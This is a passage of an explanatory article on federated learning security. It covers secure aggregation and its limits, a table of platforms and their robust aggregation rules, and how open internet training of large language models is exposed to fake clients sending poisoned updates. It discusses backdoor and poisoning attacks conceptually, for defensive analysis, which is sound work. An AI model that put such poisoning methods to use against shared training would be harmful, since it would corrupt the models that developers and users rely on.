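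- A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its hidden update is within a limit, at the cost of extra computation. This limits the damage as much as clipping visible updates would.
- The server can run the protocol separately in small groups and take the median of the groups' averages. With 100 clients in ten groups, however, five attackers in five different groups are enough to break the median, and smaller groups give each client less privacy.

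Chen, Zhao and colleagues note that many attack studies assume secure aggregation because it would hide an oversized update. In their survey, only four of nine industrial platforms list secure aggregation.

### What current platforms use

All 14 federated learning platforms in the survey offer FedAvg. The table shows the eight that the survey classes as suitable for real deployments. The other six only simulate federated learning.

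| Platform | Developer | Aggregation | Secure aggregation | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATE | WeBank | FedAvg | Yes | None |
| IBM FL | IBM | FedAvg, FedProx and others | Yes | Krum |
| MindSporeFL | Huawei | FedAvg | Yes | None |
| PySyft | OpenMined | FedAvg | No | None |
| FedLearner | ByteDance | FedAvg | No | None |
| FedScope | Alibaba | FedAvg, Ditto and others | No | Krum, Bulyan and others |
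| PaddleFL | Baidu | FedAvg | Yes | None |
| FedML | University of Southern California | FedAvg, FedNova and others | Yes | None |

The three platforms without secure aggregation list other cryptographic methods that can also hide individual updates. The table shows only what each platform offers, and an operator may have added its own checks.

Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2021 that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in real applications, citing Gboard, Siri and WeBank among others. Zhang and colleagues still named these three as the main examples of federated learning in 2025. The entry for FATE, WeBank's platform, is consistent with the 2021 report.

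These systems average the results of local training, so strict FedSGD is rare in practice, though Chen, Zhao and colleagues say that about 40% of earlier studies used it. They add that FedAvg is less exposed because it converges in fewer rounds, giving attackers fewer chances. In McMahan and colleagues' digit task, an attacker with a 10% chance of taking part in each round would have a 15% chance of missing all 18 rounds of FedAvg, but almost no chance of missing all 626 rounds of FedSGD. The published results of the 2026 survey cover only backdoor attacks, so they do not show how much untargeted attacks would harm these platforms.

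### Training that anyone can join

The low attacker shares in the production study depend on controlled registration. Some recent projects instead let outsiders help train large language models over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) by participants who could join and leave freely. Participants trained locally for a period, then sent the resulting change in the model as a compressed "pseudo-gradient", so the method is closer to FedAvg than to FedSGD.

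Each participant used eight high-end B200 processors. The cost of this hardware could keep out fake clients only if the organisers checked the work, because an attacker can send a made-up update without doing the computation. If the organisers simply averaged whatever arrived, one participant could wreck the model, as a fake client did in Cao and Gong's experiments.

*Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day public run in which 330 contributor nodes, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The system splits the model between nodes, so no participant holds all of it. Nodes in such a system exchange intermediate results as well as gradients, so a false value can spread through the model before the system averages anything.
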